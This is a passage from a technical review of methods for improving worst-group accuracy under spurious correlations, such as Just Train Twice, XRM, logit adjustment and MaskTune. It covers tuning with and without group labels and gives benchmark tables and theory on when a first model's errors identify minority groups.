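The researchers then tuned Just Train Twice using its results on different sets of validation groups. The table gives the test AUC, averaged over three runs.

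| Groups used for tuning | Digits | Chest X-rays | CelebA | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM baseline | 79.2% | 74.0% | 94.3% | 80.5% |
| Label and spurious attribute | 92.5% | 79.1% | 94.3% | 83.1% |
| The same, with half the group labels noisy | 91.9% | 70.5% | 94.4% | 83.1% |
| Label and both attributes | 92.2% | 68.2% | 94.3% | 83.1% |
| Spurious attribute only | 89.0% | 69.5% | 94.8% | 78.6% |
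| Second attribute only | 89.0% | 79.1% | 94.8% | 78.6% |
| Label only | 89.0% | 73.4% | 94.7% | 77.6% |
| None | 92.5% | 73.4% | 94.8% | 78.6% |

Many values repeat because the groups affect only which finished model the developer picks, and different groupings often lead to the same model. Random groups gave the same results as no groups on all four datasets.

The choice of grouping made little difference on CelebA, and on the digits every choice beat ERM. The pattern was clearest on the comments, where every grouping that combined the label with the spurious attribute beat ERM, while all the others, including no groups at all, did worse. Grouping by the spurious attribute alone did not help, probably because mixing both classes in one group hides the examples for which the correlation fails.

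On the X-ray data, however, groups based only on sex did as well as the correct groups, perhaps because the correlation was weaker for one sex, so accuracy on that sex favoured models that relied less on the pacemaker. Using all eight groups gave only 68.2%, well below ERM. The whole dataset had 3,225 images, and the smallest of the eight groups had at most about 40 across the training and validation sets, so its validation accuracy must have been very noisy. More detailed groups can therefore make tuning worse when data is limited.

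The X-ray experiment followed a real case in which a diagnosis model worked better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex did not help. Researchers later found that chest drains and ECG wires were more common in one sex, and that the model was using them to predict disease. When they balanced the test data for these objects, the gap disappeared. A developer who labelled only sex would have measured the gap correctly but might have tuned for the wrong groups.

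### A tuning protocol

The hyperparameter search by Idrissi and colleagues is a useful starting point. They tried 50 random combinations per method and dataset, ran each five times, and used worst-group validation accuracy to choose the combination and stopping epoch.

| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI and CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.00001 to 0.001 |
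| Penalty on large parameters | 0.0001 to 1 | 0.0001 to 1 | 0.0001 to 1 |
| Batch size | 2 to 128 | 2 to 128 | 2 to 32 |
| First model, epochs | 40, 50, 60 | 1, 5, 10 | 1, 2 |
| Upweight factor | 4, 5, 6, 20, 50, 100 | 4, 5, 6, 20, 50, 100 | 4, 5, 6, 20, 50, 100 |
| Final model, maximum epochs | 360 | 60 | 7 |

Their equal budget favoured the simpler methods. On the image datasets these ranges allow 105 combinations for ERM and 1,890 for Just Train Twice, so 50 trials cover almost half of the first set and less than 3% of the second. A search in stages makes better use of the same budget:

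1. Define the groups by combining the class label with the suspected spurious attribute, and count the validation examples in the smallest group. With fewer than 30, label more before tuning. Starting with the rare class can save work. In CelebA's validation set, all 182 blond men are among about 3,000 blond people.
2. Tune ERM over the learning rate and penalty, using the same validation labels. Idrissi and colleagues found that the learning rate mattered most. Keep the best two combinations, plus one with a low learning rate and a strong penalty, because Just Train Twice often needs more regularization than ERM.
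3. Train one first model for each combination and save its predictions at regular intervals, every ten epochs on a small dataset or several times per epoch on a large one. Discard the points at which the error set is nearly empty or the smallest group's validation error is no higher than average. Keep about three points per combination.
4. Train final models from these points with upweight factors of 5, 20 and 100, and record worst-group validation accuracy after every epoch. This takes 27 runs. Include the ERM models from step 2 as a factor of 1, so that the search can reject upweighting altogether.
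5. If the best value is at the end of a range, extend the range. Liu and colleagues chose the longest first training run they tried on three of the four benchmarks and the largest upweight factor they tried on both text datasets, so better settings may have lain outside their search.
6. Run the best five settings with five random seeds each, repeating both stages, and compare the means. If the differences are within the sampling error, choose the setting with the better average accuracy.
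7. Test the chosen setting on separate group-labelled data. Report the mean and spread over seeds, the size of the smallest group and the number of settings tried, and give ERM a comparable search.

The repeated runs matter most where results are unstable. Idrissi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 7.7 points for Just Train Twice on CelebA, so even the mean of five runs has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The five best settings ranged from 70.6% to 76.3%, too narrow a range to rank them with confidence. More runs would reduce this error, but they can't make up for a small validation set, because every run is scored on the same few examples.

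## Tuning without any group labels

Tuning without group labels needs a score that ranks models in nearly the same order as worst-group accuracy would. Average accuracy is a poor choice, as the results for Just Train Twice showed. The simplest alternative is *worst-class accuracy*, the model's accuracy on its worst class, which Ye and colleagues use when they have no group labels. It reveals low accuracy on a rare class but can miss low accuracy on a small group within a class. In CelebA's validation set, men make up 6% of the blond people, so a model that gets 90% of the blond women and 40% of the blond men right scores 87% on the blond class. Raising accuracy on the men to 90% would add only three points.

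Other methods infer the groups and compute a score from them, or fix most settings in advance so little is left to tune.

### XRM: twin networks and flipped labels

Cross-risk minimization (XRM), the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, infers groups for both the training and the validation data. It works as follows:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train a network on each. These are the twins. For images, each twin is a linear layer on top of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50.
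2. At every training step, take each example's prediction from the twin that does not train on it. Replace the example's label with the predicted class, with a probability that grows with the twin's confidence.
3. At the end, count the labels that differ from the originals. Do this for ten combinations of hyperparameters and keep the one with the most flipped labels.
4. Put every training and validation example that either twin misclassifies in one environment and all the others in a second. Each combination of class and environment is a group.
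5. Train the final model on these groups, for example with group DRO, and tune it by worst-group accuracy on the inferred validation groups.

With $n$ classes and a probability $p$ for the predicted class, the probability of a flip in step 2 is

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\left(p - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

For two classes this is $2p - 1$, so a twin with 90% confidence changes the label 80% of the time, and one with 50% confidence never does. Suppose a twin predicts "waterbird" with 90% confidence for an image of a landbird on water that it has not trained on. The label will probably change to "waterbird", and the other twin then trains on the image as a waterbird on water. This removes a counterexample to the shortcut from the training data, so both twins rely more on the background. Without the flips, each twin would learn to classify many minority images correctly. Pezeshki and colleagues found that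 XRM needs both the flips and the held-out predictions.

The rule for choosing hyperparameters is to take the setting with the most flips, on the assumption that more flips mean a stronger reliance on the shortcut. This doesn't automatically favor undertrained twins, because their predictions have low confidence and so they flip few labels. But the rule sets no upper limit on flips, and Pezeshki and colleagues discard settings in which the twins misclassify an entire class. On Waterbirds, the flips were almost all in the two minority groups, and the setting with the most flips led to 87.3% worst-group accuracy. Many quite different settings did nearly as well, so choosing a good one was not hard on this dataset.

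The paper's short program overwrites the training labels with the flipped ones, then compares the twins' predictions with the flipped labels. Step 4 needs the original labels, so anyone who reuses the program should keep a copy of them.

The table gives the worst-group accuracy of group DRO, averaged over ten runs. For the column without group labels, Pezeshki and colleagues used the classes as groups and tuned by worst-class accuracy.

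| Benchmark | No group labels | XRM's groups | Human group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 88.1% | 86.5% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 72.2% | 73.8% |
| ColorMNIST | 9.9% | 69.7% | 10.1% |
| MetaShift | 72.5% | 77.5% | 80.3% |
| ImageNetBG | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

On the four standard benchmarks, XRM's groups average 80.4%, almost the same as human group labels (80.5%) and far above no group labels (67.7%). Over all seven datasets, XRM leads human group labels by 8 points, but without ColorMNIST, human group labels lead by about half a point. ColorMNIST's human group labels only divide the digits into two sets, in which colour matches the digit's label 80% and 90% of the time. Colour is a good cue in both sets, so group DRO doesn't discourage the model from using it.

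On the two text datasets, tuning the model well mattered about as much as having good groups. XRM with group DRO did no better than standard training (ERM) tuned with human labels, which reached 72.0% on MultiNLI and 74.0% on CivilComments.

XRM also has closer competition than Pezeshki and colleagues suggest. Their table lists a method that amplifies the first model's bias at 79.8%, although they describe Just Train Twice, at 58.9%, as the next best method without any group labels. Another competitor, Learning to Split, took 20 hours to infer groups on Waterbirds, compared with 10 minutes for XRM. Learning to Split's worst-group accuracy also varied by as much as 7 points in either direction when they changed two of its settings.

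XRM's groups work less well with simpler ways of training the final model. On Waterbirds, reweighting the groups gave 82.0% with XRM's groups and 87.3% with human labels. Subsampling, which cuts every group down to the size of the smallest, gave 77.7% and 87.1%. On CivilComments, subsampling gave only 44.6% with XRM's groups, compared with 71.1% with human labels and 65.4% when only the classes were balanced. Pezeshki and colleagues don't explain the failure. One possible reason is that subsampling discards most of the data when one inferred group is very small, and the examples it keeps from that group may be unrepresentative. Subsampling can be fragile even with human labels, averaging 52.4% on MultiNLI with a standard deviation of 25.8 points.

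### A linear classifier in place of the attribute

Unsupervised logit adjustment, the method of Tsirigotis and colleagues, uses one biased classifier both to train the final model and to score it. On most datasets, it starts with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabeled images by matching altered versions of the same picture. Tsirigotis and colleagues then freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its features to predict the class. This simple classifier can't easily memorize exceptions, so it should follow whichever attribute the features represent most clearly. On CelebA, with every group counted equally, linear classifiers on these features predicted gender with 90.6% accuracy and blond hair with 75.4%.

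Let $b(x)$ be the class that the linear classifier predicts. The final model starts from the same pretrained network, and during training the method adds

$$\eta \log \hat{P}\big(y \mid b(x)\big)$$

to its score for each class $y$. This is the logit correction of Liu, Zhang and colleagues with an adjustable strength $\eta$, and with the linear classifier in place of a biased network that trains alongside the final model. Since the linear classifier no longer changes, it can also sort the validation data. Let $S_{y,b}$ be the validation examples with label $y$ and predicted class $b$. With $K$ classes, the validation score of a model $f$ is

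$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\,b}\; \frac{1}{|S_{y,b}|}\sum_{i \in S_{y,b}} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

The Waterbirds dataset has four such sets. The waterbirds that the linear classifier mistakes for landbirds serve as a proxy for waterbirds on land. Each set counts equally, regardless of size.

Suppose the linear classifier gets 90% of the validation images in each class right. Model A is correct on 99% of the images the classifier gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, while model B is correct on 92% and 80%. Model A has the higher average accuracy (93.1% to 90.8%), but model B has the higher balanced score (86.0% to 69.5%).

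If the biased classifier learns the task too well, the score becomes useless because, according to Tsirigotis and colleagues, it reduces to ordinary validation accuracy. They tested this on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% minority examples by measuring how well the score correlated with accuracy on balanced test data across many hyperparameter settings. The correlation was 0.819 with self-supervised features and 0.690 when they trained the whole biased network on the class labels. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.721 to 0.885 and 0.588 to 0.770).

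They report such a correlation only for that dataset, and it concerns the average over the sets. For tasks with few classes, including Waterbirds and CelebA, they use the accuracy on the worst set instead, so the correlation doesn't directly support the score they used on those two benchmarks.

With this score, the method reached 86.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 3.7 points. The CelebA result is more impressive, because ERM tuned with group labels reached only 77.8% there in the same comparison. On Waterbirds, ERM tuned this way reached 86.7%, so the method only matches a well-tuned baseline. Tsirigotis and colleagues also list ERM figures as free of group labels, but those figures come from Liu and colleagues' baseline, which was tuned with group labels.

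Waterbirds does not test the self-supervised part of the method, because the network used there is pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The search on Waterbirds also selected the shortest training run for the linear classifier (50 steps) and the strongest correction among the values tried. Stopping the biased model early may therefore still matter, and better settings may lie outside the range searched.

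### Early stopping and masking

*Boosting Worst-Group Accuracy Without Group Annotations* (Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang, 2021) describes an earlier method that also gets its validation groups from a biased model, trained with early stopping. According to its abstract, the method matches the worst-group accuracy of methods that use true group labels. In Tsirigotis and colleagues' comparison, it reached 78.5% on Waterbirds and 78.9% on CelebA, while Just Train Twice tuned with group labels reached 86.0% and 81.1%.

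Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, avoid a validation score altogether. Their method hides the parts of each image that a trained model relies on most, so that the model has to find other features:

1. Train a model with ERM as usual.
2. For each training image, compute a heat map of how much each region contributes to the predicted class.
3. Black out the regions whose value is more than two standard deviations above the image's mean.
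4. Train the model for one more epoch on the masked images, at a low learning rate.

Higher learning rates or more epochs made the model forget useful features. The masking threshold is the same for every dataset, but the researchers chose it after trying several on their tasks, so only later users can skip tuning. The method also masks whatever feature the model learned first, even if that is the core feature.

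MaskTune reached 86.4% on Waterbirds and 78.0% on CelebA. Masking suits Waterbirds because the background and the bird occupy different parts of the image. In CelebA, the face and hair are close together, and cues to gender may be in the hair itself. Masking would work even worse on coloured digits, because hiding the colour also hides the digit.

The table compares worst-group accuracy for methods that use no group labels in training or tuning.

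| Method | How it chooses its settings | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (Pezeshki and colleagues) | Worst-class accuracy | 66.4% | 54.3% |
| Bardenhagen and colleagues | Groups from an early-stopped model | 78.5% | 78.9% |
| MaskTune | Fixed threshold and one extra epoch | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| Unsupervised logit adjustment | Groups from a linear classifier | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Neural classification trees | Groups from the tree's own nodes | 88.0% | 86.1% |
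| XRM with group DRO | Number of flips, then inferred groups | 88.1% | 89.1% |

### Two selection rules from 2026

Garg and colleagues use neural classification trees, which sort examples into an easy and a hard node for each class. They group the validation images by the node that the network assigns them to, and score the tree by the lowest accuracy in any node. They use this *pseudo-worst-group accuracy* to choose the hyperparameters, the stopping epoch and the depth of the tree. They accept a deeper tree only if its score is no more than 1.96 standard errors below the best so far. If the best score is 80% and the worst node has 100 images, the deeper tree can score up to 7.8 points lower.

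To test the score, they computed its rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy over the course of training. The correlation was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on coloured digits, 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.71 on photographs of skin lesions, but only 0.43 on a set of digits in which eights are rare. ERM already reaches 93.9% on the worst group there, so the first model gets many of the eights right and the hard node doesn't isolate them. The final accuracy was still 93.7%, though no better than ERM's.

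These correlations are across checkpoints from the same training runs, in which the two numbers tend to rise together. Tsirigotis and colleagues used a harder test, choosing between hyperparameter settings.

The pseudo-worst-group accuracy can help rank models, but it does not estimate worst-group accuracy. All images in a node receive the same predicted class, so a node's accuracy is a precision, the share of its images that belong to that class. After the first split on CelebA, the score averaged 70% when true worst-group accuracy was 86%. On coloured digits, it was 79% when the true figure was 72%.

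The second rule, from *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), does require a group-labelled validation set. *ProME* first trains briefly with ERM and measures how much closer each training example's features are to the average of its own class than to that of the other class. It splits the data at the median of this margin and then trains the network to perform equally well on both halves. These steps use no group labels. *ProME* saves the network at several points, refits the last layer of each saved version on group-balanced validation data, and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the same data.

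Wang and colleagues refit the last layer before choosing because a network can have good features and a bad last layer. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracies of four variants of their method ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before refitting and from 90.3% to 91.6% after. After refitting, the variant that had been worst was slightly better than one that had been 10 points ahead of it. On CelebA, choosing among several refitted versions gave 89.3%, compared with 86.9% for a single version.

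A developer without group labels can't use this rule, but the result suggests scoring models in the form that will be used. ProME's own scores are probably too high, because it fits each last layer on the same images it uses to rank the resulting models. Its test results of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments should be compared with those of methods that train on group-labelled validation data.

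### Errors inherited from the inferred groups

When groups are inferred from the biased model's errors, minority examples that it classifies correctly are counted as majority examples in both the training and validation data. Tuning therefore can't reveal whether the final model performs poorly on them. The validation score also omits any combination of class and attribute that is missing from the validation data.

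A theorem by Wang and colleagues puts a limit on the damage. Suppose each true group is within a distance $\rho$ of some inferred group, where 0 means that the two have the same distribution and 1 means that they don't overlap. Then

$$\text{WGA}_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \text{WGA}_{\text{inferred}} - \rho$$

Wang and colleagues do not estimate $\rho$, but it can be large. Of the roughly 185 waterbirds in Just Train Twice's error set on Waterbirds, only 49 are on land, so the distance between this inferred group and the true one is at least 0.73. If a final model got 90% of the 185 right, the theorem would guarantee only about 16% accuracy on waterbirds on land. Counting gives a better guarantee for the 49 images themselves, because even if all the errors were among them, the model would get about 62% of them right.

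Actual results are much better than these guarantees. Waterbirds provides only weak evidence that inferred groups can work, because its balanced validation set can make even average accuracy a good criterion for tuning. When Jo and colleagues removed all group labels from their method and tuned it by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only from 90.9% to 89.3%. They note that this depends on the validation data resembling the test data. The results of 86% to 89% on CelebA are stronger evidence, because its validation set is as skewed as its training set.

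ERM doesn't use groups in training, so Pezeshki and colleagues' ERM results isolate the effect on tuning. The table gives the true worst-group accuracy of ERM models chosen by three different scores.

| Benchmark | Worst class | Worst of XRM's groups | Worst true group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| CelebA | 54.3% | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
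| CivilComments | 67.2% | 64.7% | 74.0% |
| MetaShift | 64.2% | 71.7% | 69.8% |

Tuning on XRM's inferred groups worked as well as tuning on true groups for the three image datasets. On MultiNLI it gave less than a third of the benefit of true groups, and on CivilComments it did worse than tuning on worst-class accuracy, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs. Each search covered only ten settings, which limits how much any score could help. Still, the evidence for tuning on inferred groups is much weaker for text than for images.

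Inferred groups can be useful without matching human-labeled ones. In another test, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a model on pictures in several styles, such as art, cartoons and sketches, and tested it on a style it had not seen. XRM's split partly followed the styles for houses but put every dog in the same environment. Accuracy on the worst test style was still 77.3%, compared with 77.7% with human labels, 72.6% with ERM and 71.6% with random environments.

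How much the errors matter also depends on how the final model uses the groups. *For Robust Worst-Group Accuracy, Ignore Group Annotations* shows, in theory and experiments, that noisy group labels hurt last-layer retraining whether it discards majority examples or upweights minority ones. This fits XRM's weaker results with reweighting and subsampling. Group DRO may be less sensitive because it weights each group by its current loss instead of its size.

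Inferred groups have the advantage of extending to more data without extra labeling. True labels can also mislead when they cover only a handful of minority examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested one correction method on CelebA at different layers of the network. The validation score with true groups was highest at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6. A large validation set with imperfect groups could sometimes be a better guide than a small one with true groups, though none of these experiments compares the two directly.

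The most basic problem is that the data may not show which feature is spurious, and more data can't fix this. Pezeshki and colleagues built two versions of a coloured-digit task with indistinguishable training data. In both, the digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time and its colour 85% of the time. In one version, shape was the core feature and the link between colour and label reversed in the test set. ERM scored 37% and XRM with group DRO scored 71%. In the other, colour was the core feature and the link between shape and label reversed. ERM scored 85% and XRM with group DRO scored 57%. A developer who compared the methods using only data like the training set would choose the same one in both versions, so they have to know from some other source whether the easier feature is spurious.

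## When the first model's errors do not pick out the minority group

Methods that upweight a first model's errors rely on that model learning the spurious attribute much earlier than the core feature. This roughly holds on Waterbirds. On other data, the first model may learn both features together, or make most of its mistakes for unrelated reasons. Upweighting those mistakes then helps little and can make the final model worse.

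### A condition for success

Fazla and Hashemi derive their condition from the first moments of training in a very wide network. A feature's strength, $\beta^s$ for the spurious feature and $\beta^c$ for the core feature, measures how far a training step on one example moves the network's output on another example that shares the feature. With $\alpha$ for the majority share, the output on an example starts to move towards the correct label at a speed proportional to

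$$\beta^c + \beta^s(2\alpha - 1) \;\text{ for the majority}, \qquad \beta^c - \beta^s(2\alpha - 1) \;\text{ for the minority}$$

The factor $2\alpha - 1$ is the majority share minus the minority share. Every training example strengthens the link between the core feature and the label. Majority examples also strengthen the link between the attribute and the label, but minority examples weaken it, so the net effect on that link depends on the difference between the two shares. If $\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$, the minority's speed is negative and the network misclassifies minority examples early in training.

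The table shows this calculation for two majority shares, with a spurious feature twice as strong as the core feature ($\beta^s = 2$, $\beta^c = 1$).

| Majority share | $2\alpha - 1$ | Strength ratio needed | Speed, majority | Speed, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

At a majority share of 0.95, the early errors are minority examples. At 0.6, the network moves towards the correct answer on both groups, so the errors no longer separate them. It still learns the minority more slowly, so a ranking by loss can contain information that a list of errors leaves out. The results of Learning from Failure on Colored MNIST also fit this dependence on majority share, since the method fell 25 points below ERM when the minority made up 20% of the data.

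Developers can't easily check the condition in advance, because they don't know the feature strengths. Strength also differs from visible size. In a linear model with one input per feature, strength is the square of the input's size, so a spurious feature 5 times as strong as the core one has an input only about 2.2 times as large.

Fazla and Hashemi also give a version in which feature strengths vary between examples. Training first moves the prediction for a minority image toward the wrong label only if its background is strong enough relative to its bird. A landbird that fills the frame, with a strip of water behind it, may be learned correctly from the start and never enter the error set. In this theory, the prediction for a majority example never starts by moving toward the wrong label, because both features favour the correct one. The theory therefore helps explain which minority examples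 a first model fails to flag, but not why real first models also misclassify many majority examples.

### Features that the network learns together

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tested what happens when the spurious feature is only somewhat simpler than the core feature. They built datasets in which each example is a string of +1s and −1s. One set of positions determines the core feature, which always equals the label. Another set determines the spurious feature, which matches the label in a chosen share of examples. The remaining positions are noise. A feature's degree $d$, the number of positions it depends on, sets its complexity.

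They used two kinds of feature:

- A *parity* feature is the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_d$, so changing any one input reverses the answer.
- A *staircase* feature is +1 if $x_1 + x_1x_2 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_d$ is at least zero, and −1 otherwise.

The difference matters because a network can learn a staircase in steps. In a three-input staircase, predicting from $x_1$ alone is right 75% of the time, and a network that has learned this can go on to use $x_2$. In a three-input parity, predicting from any one or two inputs is right only half the time, so knowing some of the inputs doesn't help. Learning time grows exponentially with degree for a parity, but only polynomially for a staircase.

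With a spurious parity of degree 4 and a core parity of degree 10, the network first followed the spurious feature completely and learned the core feature much later. For a long period in between, its errors were the minority examples. Qiu, Kuang and Goel also show, under simplifying assumptions, that once a network has learned the spurious feature, the gradient for the core feature is multiplied by $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the majority share. At a majority share of 0.95 this factor is 0.19, so the core feature develops at about a fifth of its normal speed. At 0.6 it is 0.96, so the spurious feature hardly slows the core feature.

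With staircases, the network learned both features at once, so there was no clear stage at which it had learned only the spurious feature. Yet even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core feature substantially slowed the learning of the core feature.

The researchers then tested Just Train Twice and SPARE, the method that clusters early outputs, on two hard datasets. One had 60,000 examples with a spurious staircase of degree 10, a core staircase of degree 14 and a majority share of 0.9. The other, Hard Domino, stacked two photographs in each image. The task was to tell cats from dogs in one photograph, while the other, the spurious feature, showed a truck or a car that corresponded to the label 95% of the time.

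They paused the first model's training after every epoch, inferred the minority group and compared it with the true one. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For two sets of equal size, a score of 0.5 means that they share two thirds of their members. The methods identified the minority well on the parity data, but on the two hard datasets the score stayed below 0.5 at every epoch.

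A low Jaccard score does not by itself show that upweighting will fail. On Waterbirds, the error set of Just Train Twice has about 257 images and includes 118 of the 240 minority images, which gives a score of only 0.31. Upweighting that set still raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points. Worst-group accuracy after the second stage is stronger evidence. Qiu, Kuang and Goel upsampled the best inferred group from any epoch and trained again, but worst-group accuracy did not improve. It ended at 42% on the hard staircase and 53% on Hard Domino, where guessing would give 50%.

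They had already used the true groups to pick the best epoch, so a better stopping rule would not have helped. The tasks could be learned, since networks trained on balanced data reached 88% and 85% accuracy, averaged over the groups. Retraining only the last layer of the ordinary networks on balanced data gave 81% and 78%, so those networks had learned a good deal about the core feature, but the two-stage methods lacked a usable list of minority examples.

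Qiu, Kuang and Goel also tried ranking examples by loss. Minority examples tended to rank near the top, but choosing a cutoff requires knowing how large the minority is, and the researchers used its true size. On the real datasets they tested, including text datasets, the inferred groups matched the true ones poorly. In MultiNLI the two features may not be separable, because removing a negation word can change what a sentence means.

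### Too few errors, or errors from hard examples

A first model can also fit the training data too closely. Suppose that on Waterbirds it classifies every training image correctly except ten of the 56 waterbirds on land. The error set then contains only minority images, so enrichment is as high as possible, but the other 46 images in the group are missing. With an upweight factor of 100, the second stage's training set contains 100 copies of each of the ten images, which a large network can memorize.

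Holding out data, as Automatic Feature Reweighting does, avoids this. But pretraining can make the first model's errors less informative even on held-out data. On the ordinary Domino images, Qiu, Kuang and Goel found that pretrained networks relied little on the spurious half at any point in training, even when the correlation was strong. A first model like that has less bias to correct, and its remaining errors are less useful for identifying the minority group.

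Other error sets are large but contain many majority examples that are difficult in themselves. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured how object size and background interact in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They cut out each object, filled the hole, and pasted the object back at different sizes, onto either its own background or one from a random class. The table gives the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 with the object in the centre.

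| Object's share of the image | Own background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 38.6% | 8.7% |
| 14% | 56.5% | 28.4% |
| 25% | 65.9% | 46.6% |

The background affects accuracy at every object size, but the network is less accurate on small objects against their own background (38.6%) than on large objects against a random one (46.6%). Its errors therefore reflect both object size and background. If 95% of images had their own background and 5% had a random one, the random-background images would make up only 7% to 8% of the errors at any of these sizes. A first model for a two-class task would make fewer mistakes overall, but minority examples would still make up a small share of them whenever majority examples are often hard.

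Upweighting these errors would mostly teach the final model about small objects. That may be worth doing, but the model would still rely on the background largely as before. Fatima and colleagues report that existing methods for reducing reliance on spurious features did little to improve worst-group accuracy once object size and position varied. The error set also includes mislabeled examples, and upweighting those does direct harm.

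### Several spurious attributes

With more than one spurious attribute, an example can go against one and agree with another. Fazla and Hashemi extend their condition to this case. The network starts out in the wrong direction on an example if

$$\sum_{\text{conflicting}} \beta^{s,m}(2\alpha_m - 1) \;>\; \beta^c + \sum_{\text{matching}} \beta^{s,m}(2\alpha_m - 1)$$

where the first sum covers the attributes that point to the wrong label for that example and the second covers those that point to the right one. If two attributes are equally strong and equally common, an example that conflicts with only one of them never meets the condition, because the other attribute cancels it out. The early errors are then limited to examples that conflict with both.

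Consider 10,000 photographs of cars, each labeled as a city car or a country car. The background matches the label in 95% of them. A second object beside the car also matches the label in 95%, independently of whether the background does.

| | Object matches | Object conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches | 9,025 | 475 |
| Background conflicts | 475 | 25 |

If the first model relies on both cues equally, its error set may contain only the 25 images in the last cell. If it relies only on the background, it misclassifies all 500 images in the bottom row. Upweighting them by a factor of 19 makes the background useless, since it now matches in 9,500 cases and conflicts in 9,500. But the object matches in 9,025 + 19 × 475 = 18,050 cases out of 19,000, which is still 95%, so the final model can rely more on the object shortcut instead.

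*A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023), which introduced the UrbanCars dataset with these two attributes, names this problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Just Train Twice showed the same pattern on UrbanCars. Taking the errors from the second epoch instead of the first helped with unusual objects but hurt with unusual backgrounds.

A good score on one attribute is therefore weak evidence of good performance on the others. Fazla and Hashemi's own method reached 84.3% worst-group accuracy on a version of UrbanCars, but that version treats only the background as spurious. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le et al., 2025) reports that extracting a smaller network from a fully trained one can reduce the effect of several spurious correlations without group labels.

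### Weak spurious signals

The benchmarks for these methods mostly have shortcuts that are common and easy to learn. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, studied rarer ones. They trained a network to tell men from women on CelebA photographs in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. This was enough to make the network much less accurate on women with glasses.

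The first model's behaviour did not reveal the shortcut. On the standard CelebA task, a strongly regularized network early in training gets examples with the spurious feature right and the others wrong. Here, its early accuracy was similar on images with and without glasses, even when half of the men wore glasses. Most men have no glasses, so the network still has to learn what men look like, and glasses help it classify only some of them.

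A second experiment shows which examples lead the network to learn the shortcut. The researchers measured how hard it was to learn each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They drew a line through 100 training images of one class (2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set). At test time, they drew the same line through images of a different class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

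When the 100 images were the easiest in their class, the network misclassified almost none of the test images this way. It learned to use the line in the first few epochs but later stopped relying on it. When the 100 images were the hardest, the network misclassified nearly all of the test images. It keeps using the line on hard images because that is the easiest way to reduce the loss.

In a further test, Mulchandani and Kim added lines to randomly chosen images. When the line was strong, almost all of the marked images were in the easier half of the data, so the hard half contained mostly images without the line. When the line was weak, the marked images were spread evenly over all levels of difficulty. The weak line still caused 13.8% of test images to be misclassified, compared with 58.0% for the strong one.

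They do the reverse of Just Train Twice and remove the hardest examples in each class, which include the hard examples that carry the shortcut. In the glasses experiment, removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while removing as many as 97% of the easiest had no effect. Just Train Twice would probably put the hard examples of men with glasses in its error set and give them more weight, which could strengthen the shortcut.

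Neither upweighting hard examples nor deleting them is right for all data. When the shortcut is strong, the hardest examples are mostly minority examples, and deleting them would remove the examples most useful for training the model not to rely on the shortcut. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels and deleted hard examples only from groups with the spurious feature. A developer without group labels has to choose between upweighting and deleting, and the right choice depends on the strength of a shortcut the developer does not know.

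### Combinations missing from the training data

The training data in the glasses experiment also contained no women with glasses, and upweighting can't make up for missing examples. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this problem directly with photographs of a robot arm holding a coloured object. The task is to name the object's shape. There are six colours, but each shape appears in only two to five of them in training. The test set contains every combination of shape and colour equally often.

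| Colours seen per shape | Combinations seen | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Logit correction | Unsupervised logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 31.3% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 67.8% | 69.7% | 61.7% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 82.2% | 94.6% | 98.1% |

Just Train Twice scored about the same as ERM throughout. With four colours, the gap between them was four points, which is less than the standard deviation of 7.7 points across ERM runs. Both methods scored close to the share of combinations they had seen, as a model would if it got the familiar combinations right and nearly all the others wrong. Group DRO did no better, although it had the colour labels.

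No choice of weights can make up for a group that is missing from the training data. To make the training data resemble a balanced test set, each example would be weighted by one over its group's frequency, but a missing group has a frequency of zero and no examples to weight. The validation data lacks the same groups, so tuning on it can't reveal the problem.

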